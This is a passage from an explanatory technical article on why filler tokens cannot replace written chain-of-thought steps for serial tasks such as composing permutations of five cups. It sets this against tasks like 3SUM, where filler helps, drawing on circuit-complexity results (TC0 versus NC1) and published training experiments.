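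The construction also shows why solvable groups are different. With addition of digits modulo 10, every commutator is zero, so an AND gate built this way would always output "false". With four cups, one or two levels of commutators can still produce a shuffle that moves some cups, but a third level always leaves every cup in place. With five cups, a commutator of 5-cycles can be another 5-cycle, so the gates can be nested as deeply as necessary.

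### What follows for filler tokens

Suppose a fixed transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens could compose shuffles of five cups for lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, which converts a whole forward pass into a circuit, would then give a TC0 circuit for the same task. Because the task is NC1-complete, TC0 would equal NC1. So if the two classes differ, no such transformer exists. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, an alternative to transformers that published analyses also place in TC0.

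For transformers with logarithmic precision, an unconditional proof that filler is insufficient would also prove that TC0 and NC1 differ, so it is at least as hard as that open problem. These transformers can solve everything in TC0 with enough filler, so if the two classes were equal, one of these transformers could compose the shuffles. An argument about how attention works therefore can't avoid the conjecture.

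For short lists, filler can make up for missing depth. Over ten shuffles, a cup passes through nine intermediate points, with five possible positions at each, so it has 5⁹ possible paths, or about two million. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one that agrees with the shuffles. It can handle 100 shuffles by doing this twice, first to find the net effect of each block of ten and then to combine the ten results. But with 10,000 shuffles, two levels would mean blocks of 100, and each block has 5⁹⁹ possible paths, around 10⁶⁹. For any fixed number of levels, this method eventually needs more than polynomially many paths. The conjecture implies that every other constant-depth method has the same problem.

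Experiments agree with this only loosely. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a set of tasks with up to 64,000 updates. Its four tiers range from variables that a program assigns only once to the general kind that includes S5. Transformers trained on the general tier failed even at the list lengths they had trained on. But transformers trained on the easiest tier also failed on longer lists, although that tier is well within TC0. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easiest tiers but got worse with length on both the solvable tier and the general one. If the theorem were the only obstacle, they should have handled the solvable tier. Models evidently fail before they reach the theoretical limit, perhaps because they learn shortcuts that work only up to the lengths in the training data.

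### A limit that needs no conjecture

No constant-precision transformer can compose shuffles of every length, even with polynomially many filler tokens, and this result is unconditional. Such transformers lie in AC0, so they can't compute parity, which is a special case of composition. If each 1 in a string of bits means swapping the first two cups and each 0 means leaving them alone, the two cups end up swapped exactly when the number of 1s is odd.

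The proof needs only two cups, and it also applies to sums of digits. If we replace every 1 in a string of bits with a 5, the sum ends in 5 exactly when the number of 1s is odd, so the same models can't add digits modulo 10 either. The proof shows that constant-precision models can't count. It gives no reason to think that ordered shuffles are harder than unordered sums, so that claim still depends on the conjecture.

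*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* collects further unconditional results for transformers without filler. With fixed precision throughout, standard attention can track only state that never changes once written, like a program's constants. With extra precision only in its attention sums, the model can also track some variables that a program overwrites, but not every pattern of overwriting. Under either limit, it cannot track parity, and therefore cannot track the cups. The limits depend somewhat on the arithmetic. A model that adds floating-point numbers from left to right and rounds as it goes can do a little more than the first limit suggests.

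### TC0 and NC1 in December 2026

The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ is apparently still open, although one can't assume that of an old conjecture in complexity theory after the AI proofs of October and November 2026. Two of the papers above, both from November, still assume that the classes differ. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Lance Fortnow's selection from the results OpenAI released in early October, lists 40 families of papers in theoretical computer science. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none separates TC0 from NC1. ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026), the listing of the field's main preprint archive, has no such separation among its reports from late October to November 21 either, though it includes one titled "NL = UL", about two other long-studied classes.

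A proof could already exist unnoticed in some repository. On November 24, OpenAI posted a paper on matrix multiplication that also contained a new kind of circuit lower bound. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that OpenAI didn't highlight the bound in the paper, and that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, spotted it. The news came out ten days later.

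Under that bound, a Boolean circuit that decides whether all the items in a list are different, a problem called element distinctness, needs at least n times some power of log n gates. Only weeks earlier, *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gave about 3.5n as the best known lower bound for any function in P. The computer-checked part of OpenAI's proof covered a related kind of network. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) added a computer-checked proof of the step from that network to ordinary circuits.

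This result is a breakthrough, but it can't separate TC0 from NC1. Element distinctness is in AC0, because a circuit can compare all pairs of items at the same time. Permutation composition takes little total work, since a tree can compose n shuffles with only n − 1 lookups. A size lower bound that allows unlimited depth therefore can't show that composition is hard. The bound would have to apply to constant-depth threshold circuits.

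The other candidate, the proof that VP ≠ VNP, doesn't settle whether NC1 and TC0 are the same. Fortnow explains on the Computational Complexity blog that the Boolean counterpart of this result would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth around (log n)² can't solve the counting problems in the class #P. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply that counterpart, and even the counterpart would only separate #P from circuits deeper than those of NC1.

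### How small a bound would be enough

A small improvement on known results would be enough to prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. *TC0 wires*, a page in an online catalogue of open problems, describes the gap in terms of wires, the connections between gates, and lists the question as open in August 2026. In 1997 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires to compute parity. At depth 5 the exponent is about 1.012, so the bound for a million input bits is only about 1.2 million wires, ignoring constant factors. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that TC0 and NC1 differ if an NC1-complete problem needs n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires for each c above 1 once d is large enough. Allender and Koucký had already shown in 2010 that it would be enough to prove, for a single ε above 0, that evaluating Boolean formulas needs n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth.

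If polynomial-size TC0 circuits can compose shuffles of the cups, almost linear ones can too. For example, if a constant-depth circuit can compose m shuffles with m³ wires, a circuit for n shuffles can split the list into n^0.9 blocks of n^0.1 shuffles each. Each block takes n^0.3 wires, for a total of n^1.2, and composing each block into one shuffle leaves a list of n^0.9 shuffles. Ten such rounds reduce the list to a single shuffle, and later rounds use fewer wires than the first. The resulting circuit is ten times as deep, which is still constant depth, and has roughly n^1.2 wires instead of n³. Smaller blocks bring the exponent as close to 1 as desired. Ruling out almost linear circuits is therefore enough to prove that no polynomial-size TC0 circuits for composition exist.

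Nobody has managed this in the decades since, and there is a known obstacle. Many lower-bound proofs find a property that is easy to test for, that most functions have, and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich called these natural proofs. Naor and Reingold designed functions that TC0 circuits can compute and that seem indistinguishable from random functions. A natural proof against TC0 would provide a test distinguishing them from random functions, so no such proof exists if they really are indistinguishable. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for three-layer threshold circuits.

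Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalization, an old technique that should let them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. It is unknown whether something similar can work for Boolean circuits. Experts also disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. Aaronson wrote in late November that he had no idea whether a proof would take a day or a year. Nine days later, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime. Such a proof would concern much larger classes and wouldn't by itself settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

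### Two senses of "inherently sequential"

With the tree, composing a million shuffles takes 20 rounds, although people often describe permutation composition as inherently sequential, which suggests about a million steps. If the conjecture is true, composition is sequential only in the weaker sense that constant depth isn't enough, so the number of rounds must grow with the length of the list. Logarithmic growth is sufficient, and a transformer that gets a few more layers each time the list doubles can keep up.

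P-complete problems such as circuit evaluation are inherently sequential in a much stronger sense. The obvious way to evaluate a circuit is layer by layer, so a circuit with a million layers takes a million rounds. No known method with polynomially many gates reduces the number of rounds to a power of log n for circuits in general, and most theorists believe none exists.

The difference is the size of the summary needed for part of the problem. Any stretch of a shuffle list, however long, has one of 120 net effects. One can work out the effect of the second half without knowing the result of the first, which makes the tree possible. For a circuit 100 wires wide, a summary of the second half has to give its output for every combination of 100 bits that could arrive from the first half. That table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰, so waiting for the first half to finish takes far less computation.

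The stronger claim also rests on a conjecture, because nobody has proved that P is larger than NC1. For filler tokens, though, circuit evaluation is the safer example. If filler could solve it at every length, TC0 would equal P, and NC1, which lies between them, would equal both. But if someone found a constant-depth method for the five cups, filler could solve permutation composition and might still be unable to solve circuit evaluation.

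## How written intermediate steps solve permutation composition

A fixed transformer can compose any number of shuffles of five cups without extra layers if it writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle and reads it back.

### Six shuffles written out

Cups A to E again start in positions 1 to 5. The list below repeats the three earlier shuffles and adds three more. The question contains the shuffles, and the model writes the rows.

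| Line | Shuffle | Row the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap positions 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | Move every cup one place right | EBACD |
| 3 | Swap positions 3 and 5 | EBDCA |
| 4 | Swap positions 2 and 4 | ECDBA |
| 5 | Move every cup one place right | AECDB |
| 6 | Swap positions 1 and 3 | CEADB |

Cup A ends in position 3. To write line 4, the model needs only the row EBDCA and the instruction to swap positions 2 and 4, because EBDCA is already the combined result of the first three shuffles. One lookup in the earlier 14,400-entry table gives the new row. The same table works for every line, so a few layers are enough to write each one, however long the list gets.

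Fetching the latest line is easy, since the model has just written it. Finding the right shuffle is harder, because the model has to keep track of which line it has reached. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how attention can do this. Suppose the text opens with a start marker and the model copies out ABCDE before line 1. When the model has just written line 3, four tokens come before that line (the start marker, ABCDE, line 1 and line 2). If attention weights these four tokens equally, the start marker gets 1/4. In the question, the start marker and three shuffles come before the fourth shuffle, so the same averaging also gives 1/4 there. The model turns each of these fractions x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length 1. Two such vectors have an inner product of 1 if their fractions are equal and less than 1 otherwise,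 so attention can pick out the fourth shuffle.

The construction works for every finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Tracking the cups takes an automaton with 120 states.

If each row is a single token, the model generates each one in a full forward pass that starts from the previous row. Six rows therefore give six dependent updates. A four-layer model applies 24 layers in sequence to write those six rows, and 4,000 to write a thousand.

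### The same list with dots

Now replace the six rows with six dots, and suppose that one table lookup takes two of the model's four layers.

| Update | Row it needs | Where that row is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | In the question |
| 2 | BACDE | At the first dot, after layer 2 |
| 3 | EBACD | At the second dot, after layer 4 |
| 4 to 6 | EBDCA, ECDBA, AECDB | Nowhere |

With filler dots, the third lookup is missing one of its two inputs. All six shuffles are still available in the question, but EBACD, the result of the second lookup, exists only in the top layer of the second dot, and there is no higher layer where the third lookup could use it. In the chain of thought, EBACD is fed into the bottom of the next column, where the filler version has only another dot.

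Merging the shuffles in pairs gets a little further. The first two layers can combine shuffles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 in parallel, and the next two layers can combine the first two results. That gives the row after shuffle 4, but six shuffles need a third round. A table that merges three shuffles at once would handle this list in two rounds, but it has 1,728,000 entries, and a long enough list would still need a third round.

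### What a given number of steps can do

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal compare chains of t tokens with Turing machines, the standard model of a computer that works one step at a time:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

A transformer that writes t intermediate tokens can solve any problem a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, but it can't solve problems that need more than about t + log n units of memory.

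| Length of the chain | What a fixed transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems that need logarithmic memory |
| About n | Every finite automaton, including the cups; nothing that needs more than about n units of memory |
| About n² | Also whether one point in a directed graph can be reached from another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

For the left-hand inclusion, each written token records one step of the machine, giving its new state, the symbol it wrote on its tape, and the direction it moved. Attention adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current tape position, then retrieves the most recent symbol written there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes using generated tokens to track the state and tape as the typical method for such results.

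The right-hand inclusion holds because only the written tokens carry over from one forward pass to the next. A Turing machine can therefore simulate the transformer by storing the t tokens written so far and recomputing the forward pass for each new token. Each recomputation takes logarithmic memory, which the machine then clears.

The bound for logarithmic chains doesn't rule out solving the cups problem with such a chain, because logarithmic memory is enough for every problem in NC1. But Li and colleagues showed that a model with only about log n freely chosen tokens stays in TC0, so it can't solve the cups problem if TC0 and NC1 differ. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic chain helps.

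Their constructions use a simplified form of attention and a slightly generalized version of the normalization in ordinary transformers. The circuit simulation by Li and colleagues, in which each token records the output of one gate, needs only a constant number of bits per number and vectors whose length grows with log n. For example, in a circuit with two inputs, gate 3 might be NOT of input 1, and gate 4 might be AND of input 2 and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4. The position encoding, the vector that marks each token's place in the sequence, also gives the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input bits, and the feed-forward network applies the gate.

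This construction needs a different set of position encodings for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's automaton works at all lengths. But it covers every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve. A circuit for n shuffles needs a number of gates proportional to n, so a chain of thought whose length is proportional to n can solve the cup problem.

Neither construction looks much like the chains that people write. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) come closer in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, where they prove that transformers of constant size can solve two basic mathematical tasks by generating derivations in a commonly used mathematical format.

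### Trained models with and without written steps

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, varying the number of layers and the length of the input. Every model had vectors of length 512 and eight attention heads, and trained for a million training steps on batches of 64 fresh examples. They compared a model trained only on the final answer, a model that wrote the intermediate steps and read them back, and a model in a "hint" condition, which had to predict the same intermediate steps at the positions of the question but never got them back as input. The hint condition controls for the extra feedback that written steps provide during training, which could raise accuracy without adding serial depth.

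| Task | Written steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 7 | The running total | Shallow models do well with hints at moderate lengths, and better with written steps, especially on long inputs |
| Composing permutations of five objects | The composition so far | Mostly about 20% without written steps; only models that write them do well |
| Squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime | The result of each squaring | Hard to learn without written steps; with them, one layer is enough to express the solution |
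| Evaluating a circuit | Each gate's type, input values and output | A large gain from written steps, especially in shallow models |

The 20% for permutations is chance, since each of the five positions in the answer holds a number from 1 to 5.

A model's failure on the squaring task without written steps doesn't show that the task needs them. Cryptographers conjecture that repeated squaring has no parallel shortcut when the modulus is the product of two suitable primes. Li and colleagues used single primes below 1,000 and acknowledge that their version doesn't quite meet the conditions. A prime modulus p allows a shortcut because powers of a number repeat every p − 1 steps, so one can reduce the huge exponent modulo p − 1 and raise the number to that smaller power once.

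The comparison between addition and permutation composition is better. Both tasks have a running result, and in the hint condition the models for both tasks get feedback on it at every position. Without written steps, shallow models could still add but couldn't compose permutations.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Ceiling of a Task*, using the 60 shuffles of A5. Four-layer models that wrote every intermediate result reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128 shuffles. For models that wrote no steps but received feedback at every position, accuracy had collapsed by 16 shuffles with two layers and by 64 with four, but was still 0.886 at 64 with eight. On long lists, these models could follow roughly the first 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. That is far more than one shuffle per layer, so they must have been merging shuffles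 in parallel.

Models without written steps solved addition modulo 60 even at length 128, but they got only a quarter of the answers right on another group of 60 elements. They had learned the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order, then guessed among the four remaining options. They failed even though this group is solvable, which puts its composition problem in TC0. These experiments therefore separate tasks where order matters from tasks where it doesn't, which is a cruder distinction than the one circuit complexity draws between solvable and unsolvable groups.

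### Testing filler on the cups

In theory, filler should fail on almost all long lists of shuffles from A5, not just a few especially difficult ones. Under a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, He and colleagues prove that on long enough random lists, no fixed transformer with filler does noticeably better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. Miles and Viola proved a closely related result in 2013.

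The argument turns any list into a random one. It inserts a random shuffle after each original shuffle and undoes it just before the next one, adds another random shuffle at each end, and merges every insertion with its neighbor. The new list is completely random, but the insertions in the middle cancel, so the original list's net effect can be worked out from the new list's. If a model did even slightly better than chance on random lists, a constant-depth circuit could randomize a difficult list in many ways at once, run the model on every version, and work out the answer from the pattern of results.

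He and colleagues also tested filler directly. When they replaced the written steps with filler tokens in the models that had scored 1.000, accuracy fell to chance. Other models trained with filler from the start also stayed at chance. The researchers then gave Qwen3 models a version of the problem in words, in which an object with 60 possible orientations goes through a series of rotations. With its own chain of thought, Qwen3-32B gave the correct final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler of the same length, no model scored above 3%.

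These results agree with the theory but don't test it, because filler failed in the same way on addition modulo 60, which a padded transformer can in principle solve. The models trained with filler couldn't even add eight numbers, and He and colleagues say that those runs neither support nor test their theorems. They had also expected Qwen3 to succeed on the solvable groups without its chain of thought, and it didn't.

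A real test would take a model that has learned to use filler on an easy group and train it the same way on A5. As lists get longer, its accuracy should stay high on the easy group and fall to chance on A5. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

### What makes a step meaningful

A written step must record enough of the state of the serial computation that the step and the next part of the question together determine the next step. This has little to do with whether a person would find the text meaningful.

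Suppose the model numbers the 120 possible rows arbitrarily and writes "71" instead of EBDCA. The lookup table then maps 71 and "swap positions 2 and 4" to another number, and it still has 14,400 entries. The chain works just as well, though a reader without the code can't follow it. A model trained on one code may fail if an experimenter switches to another halfway through. He and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy after such a relabeling shows only that this model can't use the new code, since the chain contains the same information as before.

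Suppose the model writes only which cup is in position 1, giving B, E, E, E, A, C. Each step is correct and easy to read, but it doesn't always contain enough information to work out the next one. After line 4, the next shuffle moves the last cup to the front, and "E" doesn't show which cup is last. Writing the position of cup A instead gives 2, 3, 5, 5, 1, 3. This is just as short, and it is enough to find where cup A ends up, because cup A's next position depends only on its current position and the next shuffle. A fluent sentence such as "The fourth shuffle swaps two cups, so I need to be careful here" doesn't record where any cup is, so it is no more useful than a dot for tracking them.

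The content of the written steps matters, because a wrong step carries through to the answer. If the model writes EBDAC on line 3 instead of EBDCA and then continues correctly, it gets EADBC, CEADB and finally AECDB. Cups A and C are swapped on every line from the mistake onward. The error persists because every shuffle is reversible, so two different rows never turn into the same row. Only a second mistake, or going back to an earlier line, could repair the answer. In other tasks an error can disappear, as when a program sets a variable to zero and any earlier mistake about its value stops mattering.

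Prompts containing incorrect reasoning steps can still improve a model's answers, which Li and colleagues mention as an apparent counterexample. But those errors are in the worked examples the prompt gives the model to imitate. When the model answers a new question, it writes its own steps and builds on those.

The model must write each step after the steps it uses. If it writes CEADB first and the other rows afterwards, it has answered immediately, and the later rows can't affect its answer. It could still use a different order from a human's, such as first writing the combined effects of shuffles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, then merging these in two more steps. The first three of those five steps depend only on the question, so filler could replace them, but the last two depend on earlier results.

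Once the chain is finished, the order of its steps may hardly matter, because the model only has to find the answer in it. He and colleagues had open reasoning models write solutions to competition mathematics problems, shuffled the sentences, and then made the models answer immediately. Accuracy changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. When they shuffled the individual tokens instead, accuracy fell about as far as it did with no chain. So even if a model can read a scrambled chain, it might not have been able to write the steps in that order, or all at once.

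### How few steps are enough

Writing one row per shuffle is enough, but proving that fewer rows can't work is much harder. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought are known. The strongest one for the cups is in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studies transformers whose attention heads each read only the single position with the highest score. For any finite automaton, such a model either needs no chain of thought or needs one whose length grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Tracking the cups falls in the second case, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture.

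The proof fixes part of the input. Because each head reads only one position, some inputs can be set to values that draw every head's attention, so each vector depends on only a few of the remaining inputs. If the chain were short, fixing a few more inputs for each written token would fix the whole chain, and therefore the answer, while most of the input could still vary. But the final row of cups is uncertain as long as even one shuffle is unknown, so the chain can't be that short.

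This bound also applies to parity, which a transformer with ordinary attention can in principle compute by counting, without a chain of thought. The result therefore doesn't show why tracking the cups is harder than computing a sum, and it may not hold for real models.

With ordinary attention, and assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, the chain must grow faster than log n. He and colleagues conjecture that it must grow at least as fast as n / log n. The conjecture can hold only if the model's vectors stay fairly short. Li and colleagues prove that with vectors of polynomial length, the model can evaluate a whole TC0 circuit for each token it writes. Such a circuit can compose (log n)² shuffles by checking every path a cup could take, in two levels as before. The model then needs only a few tokens for each block of that size, so the chain is shorter than the conjecture allows. For a million shuffles,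 each block would contain about 400, and checking the paths would take around 10¹⁴ gates per cup, so the saving is only theoretical.

### Whether training finds the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions don't show that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Still, learning should be easier with steps than without, because of the function's sensitivity, which is the number of places where changing the input changes the output. For the cups it is as high as possible, because changing any one shuffle changes the final row. Amiri and colleagues draw on work by Hahn and Rofin, who showed that a transformer can represent such functions only with very finely tuned parameters, which training rarely finds on long inputs. With written steps, each row depends only on the previous row and one shuffle. This would make chains of thought useful even for problems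 in TC0, and it means that the gap between models with and without written steps isn't all due to serial depth.

Training also seems to need smaller steps than the theory requires. He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only every second result, or every fourth, and so on. All of these models stayed at chance, and only the models that wrote every result succeeded. The failure must come from training, because four-layer models in the same study could follow about 30 shuffles in a single pass and so could easily have merged two at a time. He and colleagues instead take the failure as evidence that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain with half as many steps also grows with the input. On parity, however, Amiri and colleagues found that models still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third step. Rows of dots helped much less, even when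 they were much longer than the input.

The training data in these experiments spelled out the steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer, is closer to how developers train current reasoning models. He and colleagues used it on lists of 32 shuffles, starting from models that had partly learned to write the rows. After training, the models reached 71% to 80% accuracy with their chains and performed at chance without them. Rewarding only the answer therefore didn't remove the need for the chain. But the models had already seen the right steps, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found them on their own.

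*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that transformers can learn chains of thought that extend to longer problems. In practice, large models often write enough steps without being shown how. When Amiri and colleagues gave parity problems to DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, the models' chains grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

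## 3SUM and other problems that filler tokens help with

Filler makes a large difference on some problems, although the models that He and colleagues trained with it couldn't add eight numbers. The best-studied of these problems is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three items in a list sum to zero. Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers on a version in which each item is a short row of digits and each column is added modulo 10, without carrying.

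### Six dots for four items

In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items sum to zero modulo 10 in each digit, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Four items form six pairs, so a model can find these three with six dots, one for each pair.

| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 + 10 | 11 | 99 | No |
| 2 | 01 + 73 | 74 | 36 | No |
| 3 | 01 + 27 | 28 | 82 | No |
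| 4 | 10 + 73 | 83 | 27 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 + 27 | 37 | 73 | Yes |
| 6 | 73 + 27 | 90 | 10 | Yes |

In one layer, each dot attends to two items, chosen by its position in the row, and adds them. In the next layer, each dot compares its sum with every item in the list to look for a third item that completes the triple. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one. Three dots did, because the same triple can be split into a pair and a third item in three ways.

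No dot depends on another dot's result, so three layers are enough for a list of any length. A list of 100 items, for example, takes 4,950 dots but still only three layers.

The dots help because attention compares vectors two at a time, while 3SUM depends on three items at once. A dot replaces two of the items with their sum, so attention only has to compare that sum with the third item. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) shows how a single attention step can make this comparison by treating numbers as angles. For our digits, we add the first digit of the dot's sum to the first digit of the item, multiply by 36° and take the cosine. We do the same with the second digits, and the item's score is the total of the two cosines. Each cosine is 1 when its two digits add up to 0 or 10, and smaller otherwise. For the dot with the sum 83,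 the item 27 scores 2, while 10 scores 0.5, 01 scores −0.5 and 73 scores −1.8. If the model multiplies these scores by a large constant, softmax gives almost no attention to anything that scores below a perfect match. A blank token that always scores 2 receives nearly all of the attention when no item matches, and at most half when one does.

### Training a model to use the dots

Pfau and colleagues used a scaled-down Llama model with 34 million parameters, 4 layers, 6 attention heads and vectors of length 384. They trained it from random parameters on 10 million lists and tested it on 2,000. In the filler condition, half of the training sequences contained dots and half contained a chain of thought that listed the pair sums. The models that answered immediately trained only on lists and answers, for 25 passes through the data instead of 5.

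With six items of three digits each, models learned the task with or without filler. With twelve items, accuracy was 100% with filler and 66% without, which was close to guessing. Adding digits to each item had a similar effect to adding items. With eight items, a gap between filler and no filler appeared once the items had six digits, and with ten items, it appeared with only three digits.

A model trained with dots could score well without computing anything at the dot positions, for instance because the dots made training easier. To rule this out, the researchers took a model trained on 14 items and 184 dots, froze every layer except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots. Fourteen items form 91 pairs, so the model had about two dots per pair, and an efficient method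 should need only around half the dots.

The retrained layer could also have been doing the computation itself. As a control, the researchers repeated the test on lists of ten single digits, which a model can solve without filler. The retrained layer reached 100% accuracy on these with only 2% of the dots. So it relied on the dots only when the problem was too hard to solve without them, which suggests that the frozen layers had computed something useful at the dots.

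In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) looked for the pair sums directly. He trained a model of the same size and used the logit lens, which converts a model's vectors at each layer into predicted tokens. In the first two layers, the top predictions at the dots were mostly digits. The dot began to appear in layer 3 and dominated in layer 4, where digits often ranked second. When the model wrote the second-ranked token instead of the dot, the digits became readable.

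This is consistent with the model computing hidden sums at the dots, but it is weaker evidence than the retraining test. Bharadwaj's lists had only seven items, so the model may not have needed the dots. Half of his training sequences also had a written chain of thought where the others had dots, and the second-ranked digits could be left over from that format.

### When the question ends with the key

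The second task, 2SUM-Transform, needs filler for a different reason. The model has to count the pairs in a list that sum to zero, which is easy for attention, but every digit in the list has been shifted by some amount. A key at the end of the question identifies which of ten sets of shifts applies. In one of Pfau and colleagues' examples, the items 17, 84 and 09 with key 5 stand for 08, 73 and 35.

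A decoder can't attend to later positions, so the vectors at the items can't contain any information about the key, which comes after them. The model could prepare for all ten keys at those positions, but that takes ten times as many comparisons. Without filler, only the key's position and any after it can use the key, so one or two positions must do almost all the computation. Filler after the key gives the model a new position for each item, where it can undo the shift and then look for a partner.

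The filler in this experiment was a copy of the coded list with dots in between, which mimics a model that repeats the question before answering. This is a loose use of the term "filler", since the copied items relate to the problem. But they contain no results the model has computed, so they add no serial depth.

| Condition | Best accuracy in five runs |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
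| Neither | 78.7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Filler tokens therefore gave about 90% of the improvement that the chain of thought gave. The model with neither reached 75% in its first pass through the data and hardly improved after that, so it had probably learned little beyond how often each answer occurs.

London and Kanade found a similar effect on parity. The circuit described earlier tests in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. Each test depends on the entire string, but without filler tokens only the last position in a decoder can attend to all of it. With n filler tokens after the n bits, each filler position can run one test.

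They trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits, and added hints during training because no model beat chance with feedback only on the final answer. For the filler tokens, the hints were the results of these tests. The plain decoder, which had no filler, fell to chance by 100 bits. A model with two-way attention stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the decoder with filler did better still. The comparison with the plain decoder is somewhat unfair, because its hints were the parity of the bits so far, which is a more serial way to solve the problem. But the model with two-way attention got the same kind of hint as the decoder with filler, so filler seems to do more than make up for one-way attention.

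In theory, filler tokens can fully make up for a decoder's one-way attention. For an input of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal add one block of n filler tokens per layer. Each layer's block attends to the previous block, which lies entirely to its left, so every position in the block can use information from the whole input. The last block ends up with the same vectors as a transformer with two-way attention. A 4-layer model needs 400 filler tokens for a 100-token question.

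### The demonstrations have to be parallel

The written chains of thought in the 3SUM training data listed pair sums, each computed directly from the input. These chains are parallelizable because a model could compute all the sums at the same time. The model can therefore learn to do the computation for each written step at the dot that replaces it.

People usually solve problems by trying something, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. A chain of thought is instance-adaptive when its steps depend on earlier findings in this way. To test whether a model can also learn to use filler from such chains, Pfau and colleagues wrote a second kind of solution to the same problem. For the list A15 B75 C22 D13, the chain starts with `A B C 15 75 22 2`, continues with `B C D 75 22 13 0` and ends with the answer.

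The chain lists a triple only if its first digits sum to zero modulo 10. A, B and C pass, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, so the chain copies the three items and adds their second digits. The sum is 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, which is 2 modulo 10, so this triple fails. The next triple to pass the first test is B, C and D. Its second digits sum to 10, so the answer is "True".

The chain leaves out the triple A, B and D, whose first digits sum to 9. In another list that triple might pass, and everything after it would shift to a later place. The content of the eighth place therefore depends on which triples passed before it. At a dot in the eighth place, the model can't get this information from the earlier part of the chain, which contains only dots.

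The training data was a mixture of these chains and dots. In 8 of 9 runs, the models did no better with dots than models without intermediate tokens. The ninth run reached more than 95% on lists of ten items, but it scored 93.0% with only a tenth of its dots, so it was hardly using them.

This experiment keeps the problem the same and changes only the method the model is trained on. 3SUM has a parallel solution that fits into three layers, and the models in the first experiment learned it. The adaptive chains solve the same lists correctly, but imitating them doesn't lead a model to the parallel method, which it would have to find on its own. So failure with filler tokens doesn't prove that a problem is serial.

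Models trained on dots alone, without any written chains, got about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than with an immediate answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports a similar failure in a large model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler. Qwen's accuracy rose, but it rose just as much without the filler. The useful computation happens in vectors that the training data doesn't include, so a model has nothing to learn from the dots.

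*Reading Between the Dots* reports that several recent large language models have learned to use filler without special training. This is unexpected, because ordinary text contains plenty of adaptive reasoning and few lists of pair sums. The results from small models therefore show what is sufficient for learning to use filler at their scale, but not what is necessary for a model thousands of times larger.

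### One dot for every combination

The method for 3SUM extends to any question about combinations of a fixed number of items. Logicians would write 3SUM as "there exist i, j and k such that items i, j and k sum to zero", where each variable ranges over the n positions of the list. There are n³ ways to choose them, so n³ dots can hold one choice each. In general, a question with m variables takes nᵐ dots.

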